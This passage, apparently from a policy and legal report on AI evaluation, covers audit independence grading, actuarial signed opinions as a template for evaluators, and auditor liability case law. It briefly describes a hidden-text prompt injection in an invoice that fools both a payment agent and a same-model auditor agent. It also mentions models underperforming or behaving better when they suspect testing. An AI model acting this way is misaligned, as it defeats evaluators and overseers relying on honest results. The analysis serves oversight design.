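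*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, includes requirements on impartiality. The standard therefore helps determine whether a certifier was fit to issue a certificate. It doesn't govern an evaluator who measures a model's hacking ability, and a developer can't use it to show that its pathogen test was sound.

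Government guidance comes closest to explaining how to run a test. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment (NIST, 2026). In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its own guidance for outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the network's members as the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan.

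Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which a program scores each answer without direct human judgement. The program is often another language model, as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) explains. The two documents are therefore much more relevant to a 300-question benchmark than to a week-long attempt by experts to break a safeguard.

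NIST also plans a broader document on testing and evaluating AI, which it would pass to international standards bodies. According to NIST's outline, the draft is not expected to prescribe specific methods because the field is changing too quickly. This is sensible for a standard that has to last several years, but it lets evaluators justify many different tests.

| Standard | What it governs | Whom or what it binds | Adoption |
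|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Depth of a company-wide audit | The auditor, if a contract or law adopts them | A proposal; some earlier assessments reached AAL-1 |
| AEF-1 | Working conditions of outside evaluators | The evaluator that adopts it | SecureBio |
| STREAM | Disclosure of chemical and biological tests | The report, if its author chooses to comply | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification of AI management systems | The certifier | UKAS is developing accreditation for certifiers in this field |
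| CAISI draft | Automated benchmark tests | Nobody; it guides the evaluator | CAISI released it for comment |
| International Network guidance | Automated tests of language models | Nobody; it guides the evaluator | The network developed it with its members |

### Grading independence when the auditor uses AI

Most independence rules concern people and money. They do not cover an auditor who has no financial tie to the developer but uses an AI model that makes the same mistakes as the one under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three dimensions:

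- **Control of the auditor:** 0 for self-review, 1 for another team under the same management, 2 for a separate organisation paid by the audited company, and 3 for one that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access.
- **Shared technology:** whether the auditor's AI tools and the audited system have the same underlying model, alignment data, filters, tools or hosting. The same model gets 0, and a check by a person or a program that does not learn gets 3.
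- **Evidence:** 0 for the agent's own account, 1 for logs that its provider could alter, 2 for logs that an outside witness has recorded so that later changes are detectable, and 3 for records from protected computing environments that also prevent fabrication at the start.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to match invoices with orders and approve payments. It pays an outside firm to audit the agent, and the firm uses an agent built on the same model to search logs kept by the provider. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for shared technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. METR's investigation would also get 0 for shared technology, since it relied on a model that also ran some of the agents it studied.

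An outside firm's audit could fail if the auditor's agent uses the same model as the payment agent, which may justify a grade of 0 even though that seems harsh. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide text in an invoice to trick the payment agent into approving the invoice twice. The same text would probably trick the auditor's agent.

Suppose each agent misses a fifth of such invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of the invoices (0.2 × 0.2). With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, both will miss 12%. If they always fail on the same invoices, both will miss the full 20% and the auditor's agent will add nothing. Adding more copies helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5 ten agents provide less checking than two independent ones.

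The firm could raise the second grade to 3 by having people redo the important checks. The overall grade would then be 1, because the provider could still have altered the logs. An outside witness for the logs would raise the overall grade to 2. To reach 3, the company would have to let somebody else appoint and pay the auditor, and the agent would have to produce its records in a protected environment.

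Even genuine logs can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state whether each important record is complete, which cases it comes from and what it leaves out. A log that excludes invoices under $1,000 supports no conclusion about small payments, even if nobody could have tampered with it.

One of their results needs more caution. In their model, a conventional internal audit with a second agent and provider logs reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses shared a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team would report a fault 60% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 10% by 60% gives 6%, so the result mostly follows from these assumptions and is not a measurement of real audits.

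The protocol is still a good way to find the weakest part of an audit, as long as the report gives all three grades. Either self-review or the outside firm in the example could receive an overall grade of 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that a high grade can't make up for an audit asking the wrong questions.

### Which standards could help a court

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, so a standard is most useful in court if it addresses the mistake in question and evaluators follow it. AI auditing does not yet have many common practices.

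Davis and colleagues looked for published audits that examine how AI systems work with other components, people and systems. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers and screening the rest, they kept 58. Most of these only proposed or described a method, and the proposals covered more than 28 approaches. Only about 17 of the 58 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI.

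Their review also found that the people who carry out these audits often are not independent outside auditors in the traditional sense. A defendant could use such findings to argue that there was no common practice for it to breach. But the search predates the audit laws in Illinois and California, and the reviewers excluded ISO standards, partly because they could not access them. The review is better evidence about academic research than about what auditing firms do now. Still, more recent work doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections.

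How much the proposed standards would help a court depends on the evaluator's mistake. In the earlier refund-agent example, the evaluator's scoring program recorded nine failures as successes. The CAISI draft and the International Network's guidance would be the best starting points there, because they concern automated tests. An expert witness could use them to explain how a careful evaluator runs such a test and checks its scores. A defendant could reply that the guidance is voluntary, and that a draft is weak evidence of what the profession had accepted.

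AEF-1 and STREAM would help more if the evaluator had concealed something. If it claimed to follow AEF-1 but hid that the developer had denied it access to an important version of the model, a court could compare the claim with the standard. Neither standard would necessarily show that the evaluator should have caught the nine errors, since an evaluator can describe its scoring program fully and honestly without noticing that the program is faulty.

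The AI Assurance Levels could establish that an auditor did less than it promised. For example, an auditor that claimed AAL-2 but repeated none of the developer's tests would have skipped a central part of the work. The levels would be less helpful if the auditor had repeated three of 50 tests, because they do not specify how large the sample must be. ISO/IEC 42006 would matter only in a dispute over a certificate, for example if the certifier had a conflict of interest.

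The hardest case for these standards would be a test that measures the wrong thing. An evaluator might follow all the disclosure rules and grade the textbook pathogen quiz without error, yet still miss a dangerous model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Expert witnesses could disagree in good faith about whether a better quiz was available, and none of these standards would clearly settle the question.

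Insurers and other customers can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the standard into the contract. An insurer could require AAL-2, with the evaluator repeating at least 20% of the developer's tests, checking the scoring program against 50 hand-marked answers, and using test cases drawn from real use. A court could then decide whether the evaluator had done what it promised without having to decide what the field considers careful.

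## The signed actuarial opinion as a model

Property and casualty insurers in the US, which cover risks such as car accidents, house fires and business liability, must file a signed opinion on their reserves every year. Reserves are the money an insurer sets aside for claims it has not yet paid. They are estimates, because some claims take years to settle and the insurer does not yet know about others. An actuary signs the opinion personally and can face professional discipline for careless work. AI evaluators could copy much of this, including the wording for cases where the evidence is incomplete, but they would not have the claims records that eventually show whether an actuary was right.

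State regulators introduced the opinion in the mid-1970s after several insurers became insolvent, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024). The board did not adopt the first version of this standard, No. 36, until 2000, so regulators required signatures long before the profession had finished writing its rules. Illinois is now doing the same with AI audits. But actuaries already had a professional body, the American Academy of Actuaries, and the first signatories were normally members.

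### What the actuary signs

The insurer's board of directors appoints the actuary, and the insurer must notify its home-state regulator of the appointment within five business days. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, writes the rules for the opinion. As reprinted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property and Casualty Law Manual* (2025), the rules require four parts, in which the actuary identifies themselves and their relationship to the insurer, lists the reserves and data they examined, gives an opinion, and comments on the main risks. The document ends with the actuary's signature, employer, contact details and the date.

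The actuary must choose one of five kinds of opinion. An AI evaluator could use similar categories for a developer's estimate of what its model can do.

| Opinion | Meaning for reserves | Possible meaning for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The reserve is within the actuary's range of reasonable estimates | The developer's estimate is within the evaluator's range |
| Deficient or inadequate | The reserve is too low, and the actuary states the lowest reasonable amount | The developer understates the model's ability |
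| Redundant or excessive | The reserve is too high, and the actuary states the highest reasonable amount | The developer overstates it, perhaps by counting refusals as correct answers |
| Qualified | The actuary cannot judge certain items but gives an opinion on the rest | The evaluator can judge the hacking tests but not the biological ones |
| No opinion | The evidence does not support a conclusion, and the actuary explains why | The same |

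An actuary can find an insurer's reserves reasonable even when they may well fall short. Suppose an insurer has reserves of $100 million, and the actuary considers anything from $90 million to $115 million reasonable. The reserves are within that range, but the insurer may well need another $10 million. The actuary must therefore also decide how large a shortfall would matter to the opinion's users, and state whether there is a significant risk of one that large. If the actuary sets that amount at $10 million, the opinion must report a significant risk, because $110 million is within the range.

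If the actuary finds that incorrect data materially affected the opinion, they must notify the board within five business days, and the insurer must send the amended opinion to the regulator. If the insurer does not supply corrected data within ten business days, the actuary notifies the regulator as well. An opinion is not in error merely because later claims differ from the estimate. An AI evaluator could likewise be required to correct a report if its scoring program was faulty, but not if someone later discovered a new hacking technique.

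### The public opinion and the confidential report

The insurer files the opinion with its annual financial statement by 1 March, and the opinion is public, according to the NAIC's *Project History* (2003). The actuary's confidential summary, which compares the insurer's reserves with the actuary's own estimate or range, is due by 15 March. The full report, also confidential, must be available to regulators by 1 May. It must contain enough detail for another actuary to follow the analysis from the basic data to the conclusions, and the insurer must keep it for seven years.

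California's statute, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), lets the regulator hire another actuary at the insurer's expense if the report is unacceptable, but it bars private claimants from using the confidential documents as evidence in civil lawsuits.

This division between a public opinion and confidential papers would suit AI evaluations, because the details of a pathogen test could help an attacker. The actuary writes the opinion for publication, so the insurer does not need to redact it, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will redact the auditor's report. The main disadvantage is that the public usually cannot see the estimate behind the word "reasonable". California's ban on using the confidential papers in private lawsuits would be a bad rule to copy for AI, since an injured person might need those papers to prove that a developer was careless.

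### Four standards behind the signature

Standard No. 36 requires the actuary to identify the opinion's purpose and its intended users, such as the insurer's board and regulators. Before relying on someone else's analysis, the actuary must consider that person's expertise and how much of the reserves the analysis covers. According to the NAIC's draft *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), regulators also want the actuary's confidential report to state what share of the reserves the other person's analysis covers and whether the actuary reviewed it. An accounting firm that hired a laboratory to test an AI model could make the same disclosures.

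Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, *Actuarial Communications* (Actuarial Standards Board, 2010), distinguishes intended users from other users. Intended users are those the actuary identifies as able to rely on the findings, and other users are anyone else who receives them. A policyholder who finds the opinion online normally falls in the second group. The actuary must take reasonable steps to make the document clear and fair, but does not have to answer the policyholder's questions. The actuary is responsible for every assumption unless the report assigns that responsibility to someone else.

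The Actuarial Standards Board is revising No. 41 and approved a third draft early in 2026, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026). The second draft defined "intended user" but not "other user", and had a section on the risk of misuse. AI evaluators would benefit from keeping both terms, because developers often cite evaluation results to readers the evaluators did not write for.

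Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23, on data quality, actuaries generally review data for reasonableness and consistency but do not have to audit it. In the NAIC's sample wording, the actuary names the company officer who prepared the data and confirms that it matches the claims history in the insurer's financial statement. METR did a similar check when it compared OpenAI's transcripts with messages from the agents' board, and found the transcripts badly incomplete. Without a second record, an evaluator would find such a gap much harder to detect.

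No. 56 covers the models actuaries use for their calculations, such as a program that estimates hurricane losses. An actuary who uses someone else's model needs to understand its basic workings and important weaknesses. For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalent is the program that scores the AI's answers, which is often another language model.

The rules on reliance do not fit such tools well. *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that do actuarial work, argues that these rules assume a human assistant who can explain a judgement, makes familiar kinds of mistakes and has the same professional duties. It proposes that actuaries sign such work only if they can reproduce the main calculations, trace each important judgement to its source, and challenge and overrule the agent. METR would have struggled to meet these conditions in its investigation of OpenAI because its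 researchers could check only part of the analysis that GPT-5.6 Sol produced.

### Qualifications and discipline

To sign a reserve opinion, an actuary normally needs a recognised qualification, such as fellowship of the Casualty Actuarial Society, with exams that cover US insurance regulation. They also need relevant experience and must attest each year that they have completed the required continuing education. The NAIC also reviews the exams, and now accepts fellowship of the Society of Actuaries only if the actuary earned it under the requirements in place until May 2025. California's register of AI auditors, by contrast, has no test of competence.

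The actuary must also belong to an association that takes part in the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline. The board investigates complaints and can counsel an actuary privately or recommend a penalty to the actuary's own association, which decides whether to reprimand, suspend or expel the member. An actuary who loses the required qualification ordinarily can't sign reserve opinions, and so can lose a large part of their work.

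Poor communication alone can lead to a disciplinary case. An article written for the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline by one of its members discusses how mishandling No. 41's rules on responsibility and reliance could lead to discipline. California's regulator may give the board an actuary's confidential report, so investigators can judge the analysis as well as the opinion, which is public.

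Outsiders have much less recourse against the actuary. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Actuarial Opinion of Reserves and Supporting Documentation* (2023), the actuary is liable for damages only to the insurer and the regulator, except for fraud or wilful misconduct. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Qualified immunity of appointed actuary* (2007) sets a similar rule. A policyholder whose insurer fails after a merely careless opinion therefore can't recover the loss from the actuary under these statutes.

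AI evaluators would need a professional body before they could have a similar system. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a regulated AI profession whose members would have legal duties and indemnity insurance, and could lose the right to practise. Governments could begin by requiring these professionals in their own AI purchases, which is sensible because it would create paid work for the profession before every developer had to hire from it.

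### An actuary on the insurer's payroll

The actuary who signs the opinion may be the insurer's own employee. On a standard form attached to the opinion, the actuary enters "E" for employee or "C" for consultant. No. 41 requires actuaries who are not independent to disclose any relevant facts that are not apparent, but it does not disqualify them. By contrast, an accountant who worked for the insurer could not audit its financial statements. The reserve opinion therefore depends mainly on the actuary's personal duty to do careful work and report it honestly.

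That duty can conflict with the employer's interests. Every dollar an insurer leaves out of its reserves increases its reported profit, so managers may want a low estimate. The actuary has some protection. They report to the board of directors each year, and an insurer that replaces them must tell the regulator whether the two sides disagreed in the previous 24 months about matters such as methods, data quality or the type of opinion. The former actuary replies in writing, and the regulator receives both accounts. Regulators want to know about material disagreements over the final estimate, not every comment on a draft.

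A similar rule would be valuable in AI. Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no written explanation when it dismissed him over his communications with METR. A direct copy of the actuaries' rule would not have covered him, because he had not signed an evaluation. If he had, the rule would have given OpenAI about three weeks to tell a regulator of any disagreement over the evaluation, and he could have disputed the company's account.

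An employee's signature is a weak substitute for an outside evaluation. Besides the actuarial opinion, insurers generally need an independent accountant to audit their financial statements, and state examiners can inspect their records. Most AI developers have no comparable checks yet. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that even outside assessors have less reason to be accurate than an insurer that pays when it underestimates a risk. This argument holds only for harms the policy covers. A developer's chief safety officer could sign the system card, so that customers would at least know who is responsible for it, and an outside evaluator could sign a separate opinion.

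### What an AI evaluator would sign

Some actuaries already want a role in AI governance. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance* argues that their experience of trust, judgement and accountability suits them to it. *Who Signs the Opinion?* addresses a different subject, AI that does actuaries' own work. The following outline illustrates how the reserve opinion could be adapted for AI evaluators. It is not a published standard.

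In the earlier example, a model completed 18 of 200 computer-intrusion tasks (9%), and its developer's policy required extra safeguards at 10%. An evaluator's opinion on the developer's estimate would contain:

- Question: whether 9% is a reasonable estimate of the model's success rate on a defined class of intrusion tasks, and whether the true rate could be 10% or more.
- Criteria: the developer's threshold, the source of the tasks, the rules for scoring and repeat attempts, and the evaluator's reasons for thinking that the tasks measure the dangerous skill.
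- Data relied on: the logs of all 200 runs, the name and title of the employee who supplied them, and how the evaluator checked that none were missing.
- Model version: the exact model, settings, tools and safeguards, the dates of the tests, and the changes after which nobody should rely on the opinion.
- Uncertainty: a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to about 14%, and any reason to think the model underperformed.
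- Users and purpose: the developer's board, for its release decision, and one named insurer, for one policy.
- Signatory: the evaluator's name, employer, qualifications and ties to the developer, followed by a signature and date.

An evaluator who adopts the actuaries' test of what is reasonable should also adopt the warning that goes with it. The developer's 9% is within the interval, but so is 12%, which would require extra safeguards. An actuary in this position would have to report a significant risk that the true figure is materially worse. The evaluator should do the same in the opinion's first paragraph, because the release decision depends on whether the true figure is above or below 10%.

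The confidential report could take the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer typically writes the case and an independent third party reviews it. The evaluator would give an opinion on the developer's argument, much as an actuary gives one on the insurer's reserves.

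### A qualified opinion when access was limited

Suppose the same developer also claims that its model is below the threshold for biological misuse. It gives the evaluator everything needed to check the intrusion tests, but for biology it provides only a version with safety filters. The filters block 140 of the evaluator's 200 questions. A qualified opinion might read:

> In my opinion, 9% is a reasonable estimate of the model's success rate on the intrusion tasks described above, but there is a significant risk that the true rate is 10% or more. I give no opinion on the developer's biological claim. I asked for a version without safety filters and the developer refused. The filters blocked 140 of my 200 questions, so I cannot tell what the model could answer without them.

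The reserve rules likewise require the actuary to identify the item they could not judge, give the reason, and state a conclusion about everything else. The actuary must also state the amount of money involved if the insurer has disclosed it. A regulator who learns that the actuary could not assess $5 million of a $100 million reserve can roughly judge how much the gap matters. An AI evaluator can't offer a comparable figure, and the untested part may be the most dangerous.

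Actuaries may leave out a qualification if they reasonably believe the missing item is unlikely to be material. AI evaluators should rarely do this, because they would be guessing about something they could not examine. In this example, the evaluator should also decline to say whether the model is safe to release, since the answer could depend on the biological result alone.

### Claims records and rare catastrophes

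Reserve actuaries can compare their estimates with later claims. Suppose an insurer expected past accidents to cost $100 million and raises the figure to $108 million a year later. If its surplus (assets minus liabilities) was also $100 million, the increase equals 8% of surplus. If such increases exceed 5% of surplus in at least three of the last five years, the actuary must describe the main causes in the confidential summary. Actuaries also have established methods, such as the chain-ladder method, which predicts how newer claims will develop from how older ones did.

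Evaluators of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable record. Suppose 20 approved models are in use, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 82% (0.99^20). If the risk per model were only 0.1%, it would be 98%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about which estimate is right, even though one is ten times the other. Ten such years in a row would be much better evidence, since the chance of that is 13% at the higher risk and 82% at the lower, but developers would probably have replaced all 20 models long before then.

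*Who Signs the Opinion?* points out that feedback on reserves is also slow, and a shortfall can grow unnoticed for a decade. It argues that actuaries are held personally accountable because market discipline would come too late. This is a good reason to make someone sign an AI evaluation, but a signature does not make the evaluation more accurate. A disciplinary board for evaluators could punish someone who ignored failed runs but, like a court, would struggle to judge a poor test chosen in good faith.

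Unlike an insurance claim, an AI model can also react to being evaluated. It may behave better when it suspects a test, and in one of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility of being tested. The Royal Statistical Society's *Regulating AI* also warns that one-off approval is often weak oversight because frequent updates alter how AI systems behave. An annual opinion would be too infrequent for a model updated every month.

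Evaluators could reduce these problems by signing opinions on narrower claims that later evidence can test. For example, an evaluator could give a range for a model's success rate on intrusion tasks written after the evaluation, or estimate the chance that outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within six months. After 50 such opinions, clients could check how often the results fell within the evaluator's ranges. Most evaluators should for now choose the fifth kind of opinion, "no opinion", on the probability that a model will cause a mass-casualty attack, and explain why.

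## Accountants' liability to outsiders and the rule for AI evaluators

Lenders and investors have sued accountants over careless reports for about a century, and courts still disagree about which of them can win. AI evaluators similarly work for a client and know that other people will read their reports. No reported decision appears to settle which rule applies to AI evaluators. Under most of the rules, an insurer that the evaluator knew about could recover its loss, but a stranger who found the report online could not. Someone physically injured by the AI system has a different claim, which may not depend on having read the report.

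### The near-contract rule

Fred Stern & Company imported rubber on borrowed money. Its accountants, Touche, Niven & Company, knew that Stern would show its audited balance sheet to lenders and gave Stern 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet for 1923 showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger. The 17 invoices for those sales had no shipping or order numbers, and the auditors apparently never looked at them. Ultramares, a finance company that Stern had never mentioned to the accountants, relied on one of the copies to lend Stern money and lost the money when Stern went bankrupt.

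In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court agreed that the accountants' audit was careless but rejected a jury's award of $187,576 for negligence to Ultramares, a lender. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants owed a duty of care to their client, but only a duty of honesty to lenders. Ultramares could still claim fraud, which Cardozo said included pretending to have knowledge they lacked.

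Nine years earlier, the same court had held a public weigher liable to a buyer of beans. The seller had ordered the weighing, but the weigher sent a copy of the certificate to the buyer, who paid according to the stated weight. Cardozo distinguished the two cases on the ground that the certificate was meant to inform that buyer, while Stern could use the audit in any deal.

New York has since relaxed the rule a little. An outsider can recover if the accountant knew the report's particular purpose and which party would rely on it, and showed by its conduct that it understood this. *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a California Supreme Court decision that reviews the competing rules, describes one case in which direct meetings with a lender were enough and another in which a lender's unsolicited phone call was not.

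### The known-user rule

The California case concerned Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable computer. Arthur Young gave its 1982 accounts a clean opinion and delivered 100 printed copies. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert calculated a loss of more than $3 million. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended sending the board a letter about weak controls, but his superiors did not send one. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

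The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Other people can sue for negligent misrepresentation only under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement that the author believed without reasonable grounds.

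To recover under Section 552, the person who lost money must belong to a limited group that the author meant to inform, or knew the client meant to inform. The loss must also come from the transaction the author had in mind, or a substantially similar one.

In the Restatement's examples, an auditor can be liable to a lender nobody named if the client said it needed the report to obtain a $50,000 loan. If the auditor agreed that the report would go only to one bank, it is not liable to other banks. A routine annual audit for no particular purpose generally creates no duty to outsiders, even though auditors know that lenders read such reports.

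By 1992, at least 17 state and federal decisions had endorsed this approach, compared with nine states that followed a near-contract rule.

### The foreseeable-user rule

New Jersey went much further in 1983. The Rosenblum family was negotiating to sell its catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores for Giant shares. In *Rosenblum v. Adler*, a comment on the case, Stark (1984) recounts that a partner in Giant's auditor, Touche Ross, attended some of the meetings and allegedly predicted that the year would probably be Giant's best ever. Giant's managers had recorded fictitious assets and left out large debts. Touche missed both, and the shares were worthless by late 1973.

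The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an auditor who does not limit a report's circulation owes a duty to every reasonably foreseeable user who receives the report from the company for a proper business purpose. The court expected liability to make audits more thorough, and thought accountants could insure themselves and pass on the cost. Investors who got the report from a friend or broker could not sue. The California court found no principle behind this limit, because those investors are just as foreseeable.

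Only two other state high courts had endorsed a foreseeability rule by 1992, and New Jersey's legislature narrowed that state's rule in 1995. The statute requires an accountant to have known about the specific person and transaction and to have directly acknowledged that person's reliance, in writing if the person is a bank. The statute is reproduced in *The Privity Law* (1995) by NJCPA, the state's society of accountants, which lobbied for the law and describes the earlier rule as unworkable.

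### The English rule

English law reached a position close to California's through two decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In 1963, it decided a claim by Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency that had asked whether its customer Easipower could pay its bills. Easipower's bank replied, free of charge, that the company was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000, according to a case summary, *Hedley Byrne Heller*. The judges accepted that someone who makes a careless statement can be liable for a purely financial loss even without a contract. But the agency lost the case because the bank had written "without responsibility" at the top of its letter.

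In the 1990 case, Caparo bought shares in Fidelity as part of a takeover. Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had lost more than £400,000, according to e-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*. The House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) limited liability to cases where a known recipient relied on a statement for a specific purpose that its author knew about. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights at general meetings, not to help them choose investments. Fidelity's auditor therefore owed Caparo nothing for its share purchases, even though Caparo already owned some shares.

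The same reasoning would matter for an AI audit required by statute. Illinois will make developers publish a summary and a redacted audit report. This suggests that lawmakers wanted the public to learn whether developers follow their safety rules, but not that they wanted insurers to use the results to set premiums. An insurer that plans to do so should make its own agreement with the auditor.

### Illinois's protection for accountants

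Illinois limited accountants' liability by statute in 1986, apparently becoming the first state to enact a near-contract rule, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois pulls accountants out of the line of fire from third-party lawsuits*. Under *225 ILCS 450/30.1*, a careless accountant is liable to an outsider only if the accountant knew that a primary intent of the client was for the work to benefit or influence that person. If the accountant tells the client in writing who is intended to rely on the work and sends those people a copy of the letter, only they and the client can sue for carelessness. Outsiders can also sue without such a letter, as an Illinois appeals court noted in *Freeman, Freeman & Salzman, P.C. v. Lipper*, but they must prove what the client intended and that the accountant knew it.

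The statute covers only people and firms licensed or authorised under the state's accounting law, along with their employees and owners. It applies to "professional services" in general, so it would probably protect an accounting firm that conducts one of the AI audits Illinois will require from 2028. It would not protect a specialist laboratory doing the same work, or a laboratory that the accounting firm hires to examine the tests. An outsider would therefore have a reason to sue that hired laboratory instead of the firm.

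A claim against the laboratory would fall under Illinois common law, which recognises some claims against businesses that supply information to guide other people's transactions. The difference is hard to justify, since both firms could make the same mistake in the same audit. It may also be temporary, because the section expires on 1 January 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

### The refund agent under each rule

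In the earlier insurance example, an evaluator's faulty scoring program recorded nine failures by an online shop's refund agent as successes. If the insurer expects a loss of $50,000, charges $62,500 and then pays $150,000 in claims, it loses $87,500 before its own costs. Under the Restatement, damages for negligent misrepresentation usually cover the loss a person suffered. They would not usually include the extra $125,000 the insurer might argue it would have charged had it known the truth.

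Suppose the shop told the evaluator it needed the report to buy insurance but did not name the insurer. The shop also posted the report on its website, which the evaluator had not expected.

| Claimant | Near-contract (New York) | Known users (California) | Foreseeable users (New Jersey before 1995) | English law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer the evaluator never dealt with | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |
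| Insurer that discussed the pricing with the evaluator | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer who read the report on the shop's website | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Investor who bought shares in the shop | No | No | Only if the shop supplied the report for that purpose | No |

The unnamed insurer resembles the unnamed lender in the Restatement's example, so it has a good claim in California. The evaluator knew the type of transaction and could have asked how large the policy would be. In New York, the claim would fail because the evaluator did nothing to show that it knew this insurer would rely on the report.

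The customer bought a $500 coat because the website said the agent never made mistakes, and the agent then wrongly refused her a refund. Under most of these rules, she has no good claim against the evaluator because it wrote the report for a different transaction, but she can still sue the shop. The investor is in a similar position, unless the shop quotes the report in a registration statement with the evaluator's consent. Securities law may then treat the evaluator as an expert.

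Every claimant must also show that the report caused the loss. The California court doubted that Osborne's investors would have declined to invest if the auditor had reported a $3 million loss, because they were excited about the company's growth. The insurer's position is much stronger, because it calculated its premium directly from the failure rate. If its records show the formula, a court can work out what the premium would have been at the correct rate.

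### Physical injury

In one of the nine failures that the scoring program missed, the agent told a customer to post back a swollen lithium battery. Six months later, the agent gives another customer the same advice, and that customer's battery catches fire in a van and burns the courier.

The courier never read the report, but he may still have a claim under section 311 of the Restatement. That section covers physical harm that results when someone acts on a careless author's false information, if the author should have expected the injured person to be put in danger. The shop acted on the report when it let the agent approve returns without staff. Section 324A also allows some claims when a person carelessly performs a safety service for a client and someone else is hurt. The courier would still have to prove that the shop would have fixed the problem if the evaluator had reported it.

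Courts have good reasons to treat the courier better than an investor. He didn't know that the agent existed, so he couldn't protect himself as an investor can, by demanding a better report, negotiating the terms or declining to invest. An accident also usually injures a limited number of people, although this may not hold for the disasters that frontier evaluations are meant to prevent.

Certifiers have already faced such claims. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping for negligent misrepresentation, even though she had no contract with it. The magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. Her claim was easier to make than the courier's because she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes.

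### A ship and a breast implant

Damage to property is less certain to create a duty. In 1986, the hull of the Nicholas H, a ship carrying lead and zinc, cracked. A surveyor from its classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards, first called for permanent repairs. He later let the ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, and the shipowner settled for about $500,000.

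The cargo owners sued the classification society for the rest. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both could insure. The majority also worried that the society, a non-profit that worked for safety at sea, might become more defensive and spend resources on lawsuits. One judge dissented, arguing that the surveyor's decision had led directly to physical loss.

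Three years later, the English Court of Appeal reached a different result in *Perrett v. Collins*, which involved personal injury. An inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was hurt when it crashed. The court held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. Like the ship surveyor, the inspector worked under a scheme run by a non-profit body, so non-profit status alone did not prevent a duty. An AI evaluator whose approval leads directly to a dangerous release would be in a similar position if someone were injured.

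The breast-implant litigation concerned TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company whose work was more like an Illinois audit. It had approved the quality system of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse under EU law. The manufacturer secretly filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but did not check the business records or order tests of the implants.

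The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might not comply. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year. In a health insurer's case in 2020, however, it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable for violating the rules that protect patients. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

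An AI auditor that checks only whether a developer followed its procedures could argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that nobody had asked it to test the product. That would be a reasonable defence if the auditor had no reason to suspect an error, but a poor one if it had noticed that 40 test runs were missing from the logs and accepted a vague explanation.

### Disclaimers and reliance letters

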